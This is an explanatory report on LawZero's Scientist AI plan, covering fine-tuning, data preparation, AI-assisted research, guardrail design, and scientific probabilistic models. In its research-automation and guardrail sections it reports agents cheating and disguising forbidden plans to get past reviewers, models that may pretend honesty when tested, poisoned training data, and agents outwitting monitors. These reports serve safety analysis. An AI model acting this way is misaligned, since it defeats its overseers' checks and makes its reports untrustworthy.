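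The time saved on a guardrail is the difference between the estimated dates for an adapted version and for one trained from scratch. The training run accounts for at most three months of that. Most of the difference comes from preparing far more data and repeating long runs that fail. At frontier scale, training from scratch takes six months to two years of fundraising, then one to two years of preparation and training. If fine-tuning takes six months, it saves one to three and a half years. This assumes that a leading company provides its model, since LawZero can otherwise adapt only open-weight models. Continued pretraining is estimated, more roughly, to take three months longer than fine-tuning for a guardrail and six months longer at frontier scale.

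Continued pretraining on the new objective is more likely than fine-tuning to replace old habits, but the model has still read far more ordinary text than contextualized text. It would cost a developer a hundred times as much as fine-tuning without recovering the guarantee. It makes sense only if experiments show that unwanted behaviour keeps declining as the amount of contextualized data grows.

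Fine-tuning is easier to justify for an early guardrail than for a frontier-scale predictor. If dangerous agents are already in use, going a year without a guardrail may do more harm than using one with weaker assurance. A more capable predictor could do more damage with a hidden goal, and more people would rely on its answers, so the lack of a guarantee would matter more.

### Preparing data for a clean model

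Training from scratch does not entirely remove the old models from the process. Nobody can sort 15 trillion tokens by hand, so a language model will probably have to do most of the contextualization. That model's faults might then reach the new predictor through the data.

Some labeling errors can mislead the predictor, because it treats a record marked as fact as certain. If each record has 1,000 tokens, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens contains 15 billion records. At an error rate of one in 10,000, up to 1.5 million false claims would be marked as fact. Scattered errors might do little damage. But if the language model usually made the mistake when a text described AI systems as harmless, the predictor would learn a consistent bias in an area where a guardrail needs to be reliable. Bengio and colleagues suggest checks on data quality but acknowledge that their design does not rule out attacks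 on the contextualizer.

The safest response is to rely on the old model's judgments as little as possible. Ordinary software can recognise many measurements, computed results and proofs by their source, and everything else counts as a claim by default. New text from the old model can also enter the data as a claim, with the model named as its source. The predictor can then learn how reliable that model is, as it would for a newspaper.

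Less visible faults can also pass from one model to another through training data. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that a model with a preference for a certain animal could pass it on through lists of numbers that never mentioned the animal. The effect depended on both models starting from the same or nearly the same weights. A predictor that starts from random weights should therefore be much less vulnerable to this than a second fine-tuned copy. It would still learn any bias that is explicit in the records, so developers would need to contextualize a sample with several unrelated models and examine the records where the models disagree.

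A pretrained model could also serve as the explainer for a predictor trained from scratch. False explanations would do limited harm because the predictor still has to evaluate them. The remaining danger is that if the pretrained model never proposes that an agent might be lying, the predictor may not consider it. Developers could reduce this risk by adding a fixed list of explanations involving harmful behavior to every query, though this would slow down answers.

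## Using today's AI to speed up the work

AI agents can already do most of the programming and routine experiments that scientist AI needs, but they are much worse at choosing what to investigate and at judging whether a system is safe. With their help, LawZero might work 1.25 to 1.6 times as fast. The leading companies use the same tools, so this speedup alone is unlikely to decide whether scientist AI or dangerous agents arrive first. Bengio has asked companies not to let untrusted AI design its successors, and that request applies to LawZero too.

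### What agents could take over

| Work | What current AI can do | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Write and debug training code, data tools and tests | Decide what the code should do, and review it |
| Contextualization | Draft the program that separates facts from claims, and label records | Set the rules and look for consistent bias |
| Experiments | Start runs, repair crashes and compare results | Choose which questions deserve the computing power |
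| Mathematics | Look for errors in a proof, or rewrite it so that software can verify each step | Decide whether the assumptions fit a real system |
| Training objective | Suggest variants and try them out | Decide what training should reward |
| Evidence of safety | Run tests and collect the results | Judge whether the tests cover the dangers that matter |
| Compute and money | Very little | Raise funds, obtain chips and wait for runs to finish |

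A July note by Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, illustrates how this works in mathematics. Claude checked its algebra, and no second person did. But some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions, and rechecking the algebra would not settle that disagreement.

Agents could help a lot with contextualization, which still lacks an algorithm, because they could write many candidate programs in a week. But someone would first have to decide how to tell a good program from a bad one.

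### How a partial speed-up adds up

If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p / s]

Suppose AI makes 60% of a ten-month project run five times as fast. Those six months shrink to 1.2, but the other four don't change, so the project takes 5.2 months, which is about 1.9 times as fast overall. Even if AI did the 60% instantly, the project would still take four months, or 2.5 times as fast.

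The formula assumes that people do the same mix of work as before, but in practice they do more of whatever has become faster to do. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If they used to spend half their time coding, the formula gives a speed-up of about 1.8. Kwa assumes instead that the extra code is useful, with diminishing returns, and gets the square root of 8, or 2.8. His central estimate is about 2.5, but it would drop to around 2 if AI-written code needs nearly twice as many lines to do the same job.

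A company's progress also depends on compute. Using a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Kwa estimates that making researchers 2.8 times as productive would make the company's overall progress only 1.8 times as fast. LawZero's small models take little compute to train, so a shortage of compute should slow LawZero less at that stage.

### What happened when programmers used AI

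In the best-known experiment, AI slowed developers down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers doing 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Tasks randomly assigned to allow AI took 19% longer than those where it was forbidden. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%. A small group therefore cannot rely on its staff's impressions to tell whether AI is helping.

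METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the first study and 4% less for 47 new ones, but neither result was clearly different from zero. METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back certain tasks. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. The real speed-up is probably larger than measured.

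Larger gains appeared at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double output, measured in pull requests (code changes that developers submit for review). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer's monthly pull requests rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 to 44.3. The paper estimated AI's contribution by comparing each developer before and after adopting AI with colleagues in the same months. Its main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase. Two stricter methods gave 1.14 and 1.18, neither statistically significant at the usual level.

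The gain was about 44% in code projects started since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, which is encouraging for LawZero because its code is new. By April 2026 the company was spending $856 per developer each month on its main AI tool. At that rate, the tool would cost LawZero about US$310,000 a year for its 30 staff, less than 1% of its original funding. But output rose by only about 12% when a developer started using AI, and took nine months to roughly double.

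Code review couldn't keep up. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%, while AI reviewed a growing share of the code. The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes, but that measure would miss some faults.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar problem in open-source AI research projects. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use. For "fleet operators", who run many agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Lack of review matters more for scientist AI than for most software because errors in ordinary programs often cause visible bugs, while an error in a contextualizer could go unnoticed and become part of what the predictor learns.

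People's own estimates are higher than most of these measurements. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents estimated that the value of their work had risen only 1.4 to 2 times, perhaps because AI encourages people to do quick tasks that matter little. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group.

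If programming and experiments make up 60% of LawZero's work, and AI makes them 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast, the work as a whole goes 1.25 to 1.56 times as fast. The estimated dates for scientist AI already assume that LawZero uses today's tools, so only better tools, or better use of them, would bring those dates forward. If agents made programming and experiments 5 times as fast instead of 2.5, a stage three years away would arrive about seven months sooner.

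### Research with and without a score

Agents struggle with research that has no clear measure of success. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested them on the central questions of two then-unpublished papers by other researchers. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting data unlike what a model was trained on. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional chips for experiments. The original authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

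The agents did nearly all the engineering unaided. They repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after tests too small to prove much. One had planned about 40 hours of exploration but stopped after five. AI reviewers spotted many of the faults that the human experts later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

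The results suggest that LawZero should not give AI agents its hardest problems, such as how to approximate the posterior with little compute. An agent could build and test a method that a researcher proposes, but if it also chose the method, it might abandon a good idea after one weak experiment. This evidence is limited because two papers are a small sample, the graders knew that AI had done the work, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

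Agents do far better when they have a score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten known faults, including deception, flattery and overconfidence, in small open-weight models. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, saw the scores and tried again. The best methods reduced all ten faults, even on tests the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

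For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours on each of their ideas for correcting seven of the faults. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. But each agent cost about US$4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, plus the cost of the chips, so LawZero could afford hundreds of such searches.

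Scientist AI's fine-tuning experiments are well suited to being sped up by today's AI agents, since calibration is easy to score. But consequence invariance, as Bengio and colleagues define it, restricts an agent to scores from the fixed dataset, so the agent could not select a predictor because it had the best effects when used.

### Why rivals' gains matter

Faster work helps LawZero only if the danger does not come closer at the same rate. Suppose scientist AI needs four years and dangerous agents need three. If AI makes both sides twice as fast, they take two years and one and a half, and scientist AI is still late. To arrive first, it needs

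LawZero's speed-up / rivals' speed-up > LawZero's original time / rivals' original time

In this example the right-hand side is 4/3. If the rivals become twice as fast, LawZero must become more than 2.67 times as fast.

Speeding up safety and capabilities research equally can even make things worse, because research tools may do little to shorten the time it takes to adopt a guardrail. If a guardrail needs two years of research and one year of installation, and the danger is four years away, the guardrail is in use a year early. If research on both sides becomes three times as fast but installation still takes a year, the guardrail is in use after 20 months, four months after the danger arrives.

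LawZero has some advantages over the AI companies. Its code is new, its early experiments are cheap, and it can start using good public tools now. But the companies can use their best models before releasing them, and they have far more compute to run agents on. METR's October estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That is already above the range given here for LawZero, although the two figures have different starting points. Kwa adds that compute at AI companies triples each year, which by itself would multiply their effective research input by about 1.6 each year.

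The companies' goals are also easier to measure. An agent can quickly learn whether a change made a model better at programming. Chen and colleagues warn that harder safety failures may appear only when agents work for days, so each attempted fix would take much longer to test. For this reason, they expect safety research to improve more slowly than capability. LawZero is therefore likely to gain less from AI than its rivals, except while it is building small models.

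### The objection to using untrusted AI

Bengio's objection, as he explained to Wiblin, is that models can often tell when they are being tested, so a model that seems honest may be pretending. Wiblin thought companies would most likely automate their research anyway and feel reassured because the AI had monitored itself and reported nothing wrong.

Anthropic has already tried something similar on a small scale. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 approaches in about 60 hours. With the best one, the model scored 65% in an audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The audit covered the same ten faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to correct, so it couldn't show whether the model had acquired others.

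LawZero would face Bengio's objection if it used agents to build scientist AI. The consequences could be worse in one respect, because the July safety argument depends on a neutral prior and dataset. If an agent altered the data so that AI systems looked harmless, the exact posterior would also make them look harmless, and better training would bring the predictor closer to that wrong answer. The bound would not reveal the error, because it measures danger using the same posterior.

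On the other hand, LawZero would not slow the companies down by refusing to use agents. With a speed-up of 1.25 to 1.56, a project that takes three years with AI would take 3.75 to 4.7 years without it. Bengio's request also concerns design, and restarting a crashed training run is not design. The boundary is less clear for code that prepares data, where even a short rule about which websites count as sources of measurements affects what the predictor treats as certain.

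### Whether people can check the work

One compromise is to use agents only where people can check the output. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) partly support this idea. They call a task "crisp" if experts agree on what counts as success, as they do for mathematical proofs. There is no such agreement on how to decide whether a set of experiments shows that an AI system is safe, and people often misjudge this.

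They argue that AI-written safety research could be badly misleading even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Training rewards work that looks right to reviewers, so the remaining errors tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Results can also share an error, so ten reassuring papers that depend on the same mistaken assumption may provide little more evidence than a single paper.

Checking works well for some of LawZero's tasks. If an agent writes a faster version of a training routine, staff can run the old and new versions on the same data and compare the results. Software can also confirm that the July bound follows from its assumptions, but not that C and R are small in a real system, the claim critics are most likely to dispute.

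Contextualization is harder to check. If one record in every 100,000 marked a false claim as fact, a random check of 10,000 records would have only about a 10% chance of finding even one error. If all the errors concerned AI systems, checking records on that subject would find them much sooner, but someone would have to think to look there.

Even crisp tasks can contain decisions that tests do not cover. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that puts the word "scheming" in the name of a test file. The code could work perfectly, but the model could learn from the file name that it is being tested for scheming.

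Agents also cheat sometimes. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents reran the same method hoping for a luckier score, but a few disguised forbidden plans to get them past a reviewer. The reviewer and the monitor that looked for cheating both ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so they may have missed some cases. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7, in which the model tried to cheat 45% of the time when a coding task was impossible.

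Dividing work into checkable and uncheckable is therefore useful but incomplete. A check can show that an output meets a stated requirement, but people still have to make sure that the requirements cover everything important. LawZero could let agents write most of its code while its staff write the training objective, the final safety tests and the rules for marking records as fact. Those rules might be short enough to read line by line if they treat everything as a claim unless it comes from an approved source.

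This caution would slow the work. If it reduced the share of work that AI speeds up from 60% to 40%, the overall speed-up would fall from 1.56 to 1.32. A project that takes three years at the higher speed-up would take about seven months longer, as much time as LawZero would save if its agents became twice as fast.

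## A guardrail as the first product

A guardrail is the stage of scientist AI most likely to arrive in time to help. But harmful actions are rare, so even with an accurate guardrail, most of the blocked actions would be harmless. LawZero also expects a guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it guards, so each new generation of agents could be too capable for the previous guardrail.

### How it would check an action

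Suppose an agent that maintains a hospital's computers wants to delete old backups because a disk is nearly full. Before the deletion can run, a separate program sends the predictor the proposed action, the agent's instructions and recent history, and a description of a harm people have chosen to guard against, such as the permanent loss of patients' records. The explainer then proposes hypotheses that affect the answer, the most important being that no other copy of the records exists.

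Say the predictor gives a 97% chance that there is another copy, in which case the deletion has a 0.1% chance of losing the records. If there is no other copy, the chance is 60%. The overall probability of harm is

0.97 × 0.001 + 0.03 × 0.6 ≈ 0.019, or 1.9%

Under the 2025 plan, the guardrail blocks the action if this figure is above a fixed limit, say 1%. In the July 2026 version, Bengio and colleagues instead compare it with the risk of doing nothing. They work with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and block when

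ln(odds of harm with the action / odds of harm without it) ≥ α

If the records have a 0.2% chance of being lost anyway, the deletion raises the odds almost tenfold, and the left side is about 2.3. Setting α at 0.7 allows the odds to only roughly double, so the guardrail blocks the deletion. Comparing the odds with and without the action helps when the risk is high whatever the agent does. If the records already had a 5% chance of being lost, a fixed 1% limit would block even a harmless action.

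This rule works only if doing nothing is safe. If the full disk would shut down the hospital's systems overnight, blocking the deletion could also hurt patients. Bengio and colleagues note that an agent therefore needs a cautious default, which in this case might be to call a technician.

The agent can also try again. *OSGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail for computer-operating agents that is itself a prompted language model. When the guardrail blocks an action, it returns a short reason and the agent proposes something else. If the guardrail approves nothing within a set number of attempts, the task fails. The hospital's agent could respond to a block by confirming that a second copy exists, which would make the deletion much less risky.

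A limit on each action's risk doesn't limit the total risk. If a thousand actions each carry an independent 0.01% chance of harm, the chance that at least one causes harm is about 9.5%. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the whole deployment a risk budget and dividing it among the actions, but leave the details for later work. Keeping the total below 1% would allow each of the thousand actions a risk of only about 0.001%, and a predictor would need to be very accurate to recognise probabilities that small.

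### Why uncertainty makes it cautious

A model that used only the most likely explanation, that another copy exists, would estimate the risk as 0.1%. The average is 19 times higher because it includes the unlikely case in which the deletion would be a disaster.

Bengio and colleagues would treat the wording of safety rules the same way. A ban on sharing "patient data" might cover only names and diagnoses, or also appointment times. The guardrail estimates the chance that an action breaks the rule under at least one plausible reading, so an agent can't get approval just by choosing the most convenient reading.

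Bengio and other researchers worked out a stricter approach in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). It relies on the fact that evidence rarely counts heavily against the correct theory. For any δ between 0 and 1,

P(the correct theory's weight ever falls below δ × its starting weight) ≤ δ

If the correct theory starts with a weight of 0.2, there is at most a 10% chance that its weight ever falls below 0.02. A guardrail could therefore use the highest estimate of harm among all theories with a weight of at least 0.02. There would then be at least a 90% chance that its estimate is never lower than the correct theory's. In the hospital example, the theory that there is no other copy has a weight of 0.03, so the guardrail would report a risk of 60% instead of 1.9%.

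This caution would block many harmless actions, because they look dangerous under some theory with a weight of 0.03. Developers would also have to guess where to put the cut-off, since nobody knows the correct theory's starting weight. If the explainer never generates the correct theory, neither the average nor the stricter rule gives any protection.

### What a million checks would produce

Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, and a guardrail catches 99% of harmful actions but wrongly stops 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million actions, 100 are harmful, and the guardrail catches 99 of them. It also stops 9,999 harmless actions, so only about 1% of the actions it stops are harmful. Reviewing each stop for one minute would take a person 168 hours, or about four working weeks, and the reviewer might soon start approving actions without looking closely.

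Reducing false stops has a large effect on this workload:

| Harmless actions wrongly stopped | Caught | Missed | False stops | Share of stops that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 1 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 99 | 1 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99 | 1 | 100 | 50% |

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithm can block every dangerous program without also blocking some safe ones, if "dangerous" refers to what the program does. The proof doesn't rule out guardrails with very low error rates in practice, but developers have to decide whether they would rather let some dangerous programs through or block some safe ones.

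Better calibration would help them decide by showing how much risk each action carries, even if it didn't change which actions look most suspicious. Suppose 148 of the 10,098 stopped actions each have a 60% chance of being harmful, and the other 9,950 each have a 0.1% chance. About 89 actions in the first group and 10 in the second would then be harmful.

If a harmful action costs US$50,000 and a needless stop costs US$100, a well-calibrated guardrail would let the larger group through, because at the true probability of 0.1% the expected harm is US$50 per action. False stops would fall from 9,999 to about 59, while misses would rise from 1 to about 11. A guardrail that overstated the risk as 5% would calculate an expected harm of US$2,500 and still stop the whole group. If a harmful action cost US$1 million, stopping the whole group would be right even at 0.1%. Good calibration therefore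 lets a hospital and a photo-editing company use the same predictor with different limits.

Such small probabilities are hard to check. If a guardrail catches 99 of 100 harmful actions in a test, its true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 94.6%. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000, developers would have to test it on about 3,000 harmful actions without a single miss. Those test cases would also have to resemble what agents do in real use.

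### Keeping up with the agents

The 2025 plan requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent, so that the agent can't easily get around it. When Bengio launched LawZero, he repeated that the guardrail had to be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors, according to TRT World. An agent that understands a computer network better than the guardrail does could propose a harmful change that looks routine to the guardrail.

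The first product would therefore have to keep up with improving agents. Suppose LawZero takes the best available model and spends six months turning it into a guardrail. If the length of task agents can handle doubles every four months, the newest agents will handle tasks 2.8 times as long when the guardrail is ready as when work on it began, and about 23 times as long a year after that. If the doubling time is seven months, those figures fall to 1.8 and about six. Task length is only a rough measure of an agent's ability to outwit a guardrail, but these figures suggest that LawZero would need to update its product at least once a year.

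Each update would need to start from a newer and more capable model. A fine-tuned guardrail therefore improves only as fast as the companies' models do, and those models also make agents more dangerous. LawZero would need access to the companies' best models or have to rely on open-weight ones, which may be less capable. It plans to build dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada with its new government funding, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. That would help with repeated fine-tuning but not be enough to train a frontier-scale model.

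### Whether a weaker guardrail could be enough

A guardrail less capable than the agent it checks might still be enough, because its task is narrower. The agent may have to search through thousands of plans, while the guardrail has to judge only the one the agent proposes. This argument is strongest when the harm is easy to recognise. During the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, for example, a much weaker model might have recognised that the agents were breaking into another company's systems. The argument is weaker when the harm depends on details, such as whether a small change to a program creates a security hole, because the guardrail may then need to understand the program as well as the agent that wrote it does.

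For narrow tasks, fixed rules can work better than prediction. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) tested agents in several specialised settings. In 20% to 78% of attempts without fixed rules, the agents broke requirements that software could have enforced. Rules built into the software prevented all of these violations, and the agents remained at least as useful. A hospital could forbid its agent to delete any backup until software has confirmed that a second copy exists. LawZero's guardrail would add the most where nobody can write such a rule in advance.

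A weaker predictor could also compensate by answering easy questions directly and running the explainer only for difficult ones. Suppose this slower check takes 100 times as much computation as a quick one. Applying it only to the 10,098 stopped actions would use about as much computation as the original million quick checks. If it released 95% of the false stops and 2 of the 99 harmful actions, 500 false stops would remain and misses would rise from 1 to 3. The slower check could not correct the original miss, because the quick check had already approved that action. More computation also can't supply a fact that the predictor never learned.

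A company could also use one model as both agent and guardrail. The guardrail would then always be as capable as the agent, and the company would need to train only one large model. Chen and colleagues did this with their monitor for cheating. But both may make the same mistake. If half of the 100 harmful actions came from false beliefs that the guardrail shared, and it approved all of those, misses would rise from 1 to about 50.

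In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest it would be safer to turn scientist AI itself into an agent with its own guardrails. They think strong guarantees for a guarded general agent would probably require limits on how developers build the agent, as well as checks on what it does. But turning scientist AI into an agent comes in the last stage of the plan, so it can't make an early guardrail more reliable.

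### What it would add to existing monitors

Companies already use AI to screen other AI. In 2025, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic reported that their classifiers, which block help with dangerous weapons, increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points, or about 3,800 per million requests, and increased computation by 23.7%. Screening a chatbot is easier in some ways than judging an agent's actions, but these figures are a standard for LawZero to meet.

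A fine-tuned guardrail could give a probability for each specified harm and show the hypotheses behind it, rather than just a "safe" or "unsafe" verdict. The operator could then set the limit and see why an action looked risky. Training on contextualized data should also make the guardrail harder to fool. If the hospital's agent wrote "I have already checked the backups", the guardrail would treat this as a claim that might be false. Bengio and colleagues expect the same approach to help against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to an AI in a document or web page. The guardrail would treat the hidden text as something a person wrote, with no authority over its answer.

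LawZero has not published a catch rate, false-stop rate or response time for such a guardrail. In LawZero's July statement, Iulian Serban, its head of research and development, predicted that Scientist AI would evaluate other systems "more accurately and honestly", but that system does not yet exist. A language model prompted to state probabilities and list hypotheses might do nearly as well. The fine-tuned version would also lack the July 2026 safety guarantee.

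LawZero's guardrail could still be useful without being better than existing monitors. Suppose a company's monitor misses 10 of 100 harmful actions, and the guardrail catches 5 of those 10. The number that get through falls by half, even if the guardrail would do worse than the monitor on its own. This works only if the two make different mistakes, so a guardrail built from another company's model might add more protection than a slightly better one built from the agent's own model. *AI Safety* (2026) also recommends overlapping protections that combine Scientist AI's predictions with independent verification and controls on how people operate the system.

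### How long it might stay useful

Without updates, a fine-tuned guardrail might remain useful against the newest agents for about a year, a rough estimate based on how quickly the gap in task length grows. It could last longer against older agents, whose abilities change little after release, and against harms that are easy to recognise, such as deleting records or attacking an outside server. It would probably become unreliable first at monitoring AI research, where a few changed lines of training code could give the next model an unintended goal.

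A guardrail built to the full design would be harder to update than ordinary software. A company would normally release several versions and keep the one that led to the fewest accidents, but consequence invariance forbids this. Developers could still add records of past accidents to the data for the next training run and openly adjust the blocking limit. Developers of a fine-tuned guardrail would have less reason to follow consequence invariance, since they have no guarantee to lose by breaking it.

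If an adapted guardrail arrived in late 2027, the early end of its estimated range, it could prevent serious accidents even if it worked for only a year. One that arrived at the end of 2029 would have to be built on a model much more capable than today's to be of any use against the agents of that time.

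## Probabilistic models for single scientific fields

Probabilistic models built for one scientific field are already useful, most clearly in weather forecasting. But the weather models only predict, and researchers have tested the models that infer causes mostly on small problems. In each field, people give the model its variables and a way to score its answers, whereas scientist AI would have to find both in ordinary language. Success in one field is therefore good evidence that particular methods work, but weak evidence that a general system is close.

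### Designing molecules and materials

Chemists use GFlowNets to propose new molecules. A typical recent version comes from Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizable Molecular Generation via Soft-constrained GFlowNets with Rich Chemical Priors*; Bengio is one of the authors. It starts from a language model that writes molecules as strings of letters and symbols. One program scores each molecule for a desired property, such as how tightly it binds to a protein, and another looks for a way to make it. Training then aims for

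P(molecule) ∝ score × prior plausibility × (1 if a chemist could make it, otherwise 0)

Suppose the language model gives three molecules prior probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their scores are 1, 4 and 10. Multiplying each prior by its score gives 0.6 for the first molecule and 1.2 for the second. If nobody can make the third, its product is set to 0. The network should then choose the first molecule a third of the time and the second two-thirds of the time.

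This resembles Bayes' rule, but the score measures how useful a molecule would be, while scientist AI needs a measure of how well a theory explains the evidence. The network therefore generates designs without explaining anything. If it produces a molecule two-thirds of the time, that does not mean the molecule has a two-thirds chance of working. Chemists also cannot see why the network produced one design rather than another, which *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025) describes as an obstacle to its use.

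The main attraction of these models is the variety of candidates they propose, which helps when the score used to choose among them is unreliable. *Energy-based generative models for monoclonal antibodies* (Pereira, Minoux and colleagues, 2025) used a GFlowNet and an older sampling method to design antibodies. Its program for predicting binding strength had a correlation of 0.58 with laboratory measurements, so it accounted for only about a third of the variation. The paper also assumed just one round of laboratory tests. Suppose each family of similar molecules has a 20% chance of working, and its members all succeed or fail together. Testing ten molecules from one family gives a 20% chance of success, but testing one from each of ten unrelated families gives 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

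Kim and colleagues found that software could suggest a way to make more than 95% of their molecules, but they acknowledge that their field often relies on computer benchmarks alone. *Designing the Haystack* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied a GFlowNet to 96 drug targets, using simulated binding and predicted properties such as toxicity. In materials science, *Generative Models for Crystalline Materials* (2025) describes a similar approach, Crystal-GFN, which chooses a crystal's symmetry, then its chemical composition, then the dimensions of its repeating unit. Its developers checked the results with physics simulations.

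A search for new antibiotics shows how misleading such computer scores can be. In *SyntheMol-RL*, Swanson, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a reinforcement learning model that assembles molecules from parts chemists can buy. For comparison, they ran a GFlowNet without that restriction. It produced 1,152 promising molecules, while two versions of their own model produced 186 and 205. But chemists at two suppliers offered to make only some of the molecules from the GFlowNet and another unrestricted model, at up to 62 times the cost. Of the 79 molecules Swanson and colleagues obtained from their own model, 13 strongly inhibited the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, and one worked against infected wounds in mice.

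Their model's advantage probably came more from its restricted choice of parts than from reinforcement learning, since the model also picks parts in proportion to their predicted value. Zhu and colleagues' GFlowNet and the earlier *RGFN* (2024) have a similar restriction.

The antibiotic experiment also gives a rough check on calibration. The molecules shortlisted from the two versions of the model had typical predicted scores of 0.76 and 0.72. Of the shortlisted molecules that were made and tested in the laboratory, 29% from the first version worked, compared with 5% from the second. The laboratory test was stricter than the one behind the scores, so the scores should not match these percentages exactly. But the small difference in scores did not predict the nearly sixfold difference in success rates.

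### Inferring causes

Bayesian causal discovery is much closer to what scientist AI would do. It takes a table of measurements, such as the activity of several genes in many cells, and produces a collection of graphs, each with a probability. The arrows in each graph show which variables directly affect others. In *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022) trained a GFlowNet to build such graphs one arrow at a time. Each graph's score combines how plausible it was before seeing the data with how well it explains the data.

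Suppose the activity of genes A and B rises and falls together. The posterior might give a probability of 0.45 to A driving B, 0.45 to B driving A, and 0.10 to coincidence. A method that kept only the best graph would have to choose a direction arbitrarily. More measurements of the same kind may not show which direction is right, because both can predict the same pattern.

An experiment could help, and Bengio and colleagues (2025) describe how scientist AI might choose one. The value of an experiment is its expected information gain:

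information gain = H(outcome) − average H(outcome | theory)

H measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has an uncertainty of one bit. Suppose there is a 45% chance that gene A drives B, and a biologist switches off A. B's activity has a 90% chance of falling if A drives B, and a 10% chance otherwise. The overall chance of a fall is 46%, which gives an uncertainty of 0.995 bits. Someone who knew whether A drives B would still have an uncertainty of 0.469 bits about the result, so the expected information gain is about 0.53 bits. If B's activity does fall, the probability that A drives B rises from 45% to 88%.

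Calculating this for every possible experiment would take too long. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate it from invented examples, each with an experiment, a theory and an outcome that the theory predicts. A GFlowNet would then propose experiments with high estimates, and people would decide which to carry out. *Why Pool When You Can Flow?* (2025) applies GFlowNets to a related problem, choosing which new data a model should learn from.

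Causal discovery also allows an unusually direct test of the inference. Five variables have 29,281 possible graphs, few enough for a computer to score them all and calculate the exact posterior. On small graphs, Deleu and colleagues' network closely matched the exact answer. This check soon becomes impossible as variables are added, since ten variables have about 4 × 10¹⁸ possible graphs. *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (2023) extended the method to estimate both the graph and how strongly each cause acts.

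A system can match the exact posterior and still be miscalibrated in the real world. Suppose an unmeasured third gene drives both A and B. When the biologist switches off A, B's activity probably stays the same. The system then raises the probability that B drives A to 75%, although neither gene affects the other. It calculates correctly, but the explanations it considered did not include a third gene. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to test the system's causal claims in new laboratory experiments, which were not part of the comparison with exact posteriors.

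### Forecasting the weather

Weather models have by far the strongest record in practical use. Forecasters traditionally run a physics model many times from slightly different starting conditions to produce a set of forecasts, called an ensemble. If it rains in 30 of 50 runs, they can give a 60% chance of rain. GenCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind, generates ensembles much faster. It learned from 40 years of past weather, and it predicts the atmosphere in 12-hour steps up to 15 days ahead. In 2024 its developers reported that it beat the leading physics ensemble, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), on 97.2% of 1,320 measures and could produce a forecast in eight minutes.

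Google DeepMind's next model, which Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) describe in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, combines several separately trained networks and adds random variation to each. This is close to the deep ensembles that competed so well with more elaborate Bayesian methods. Training minimizes the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

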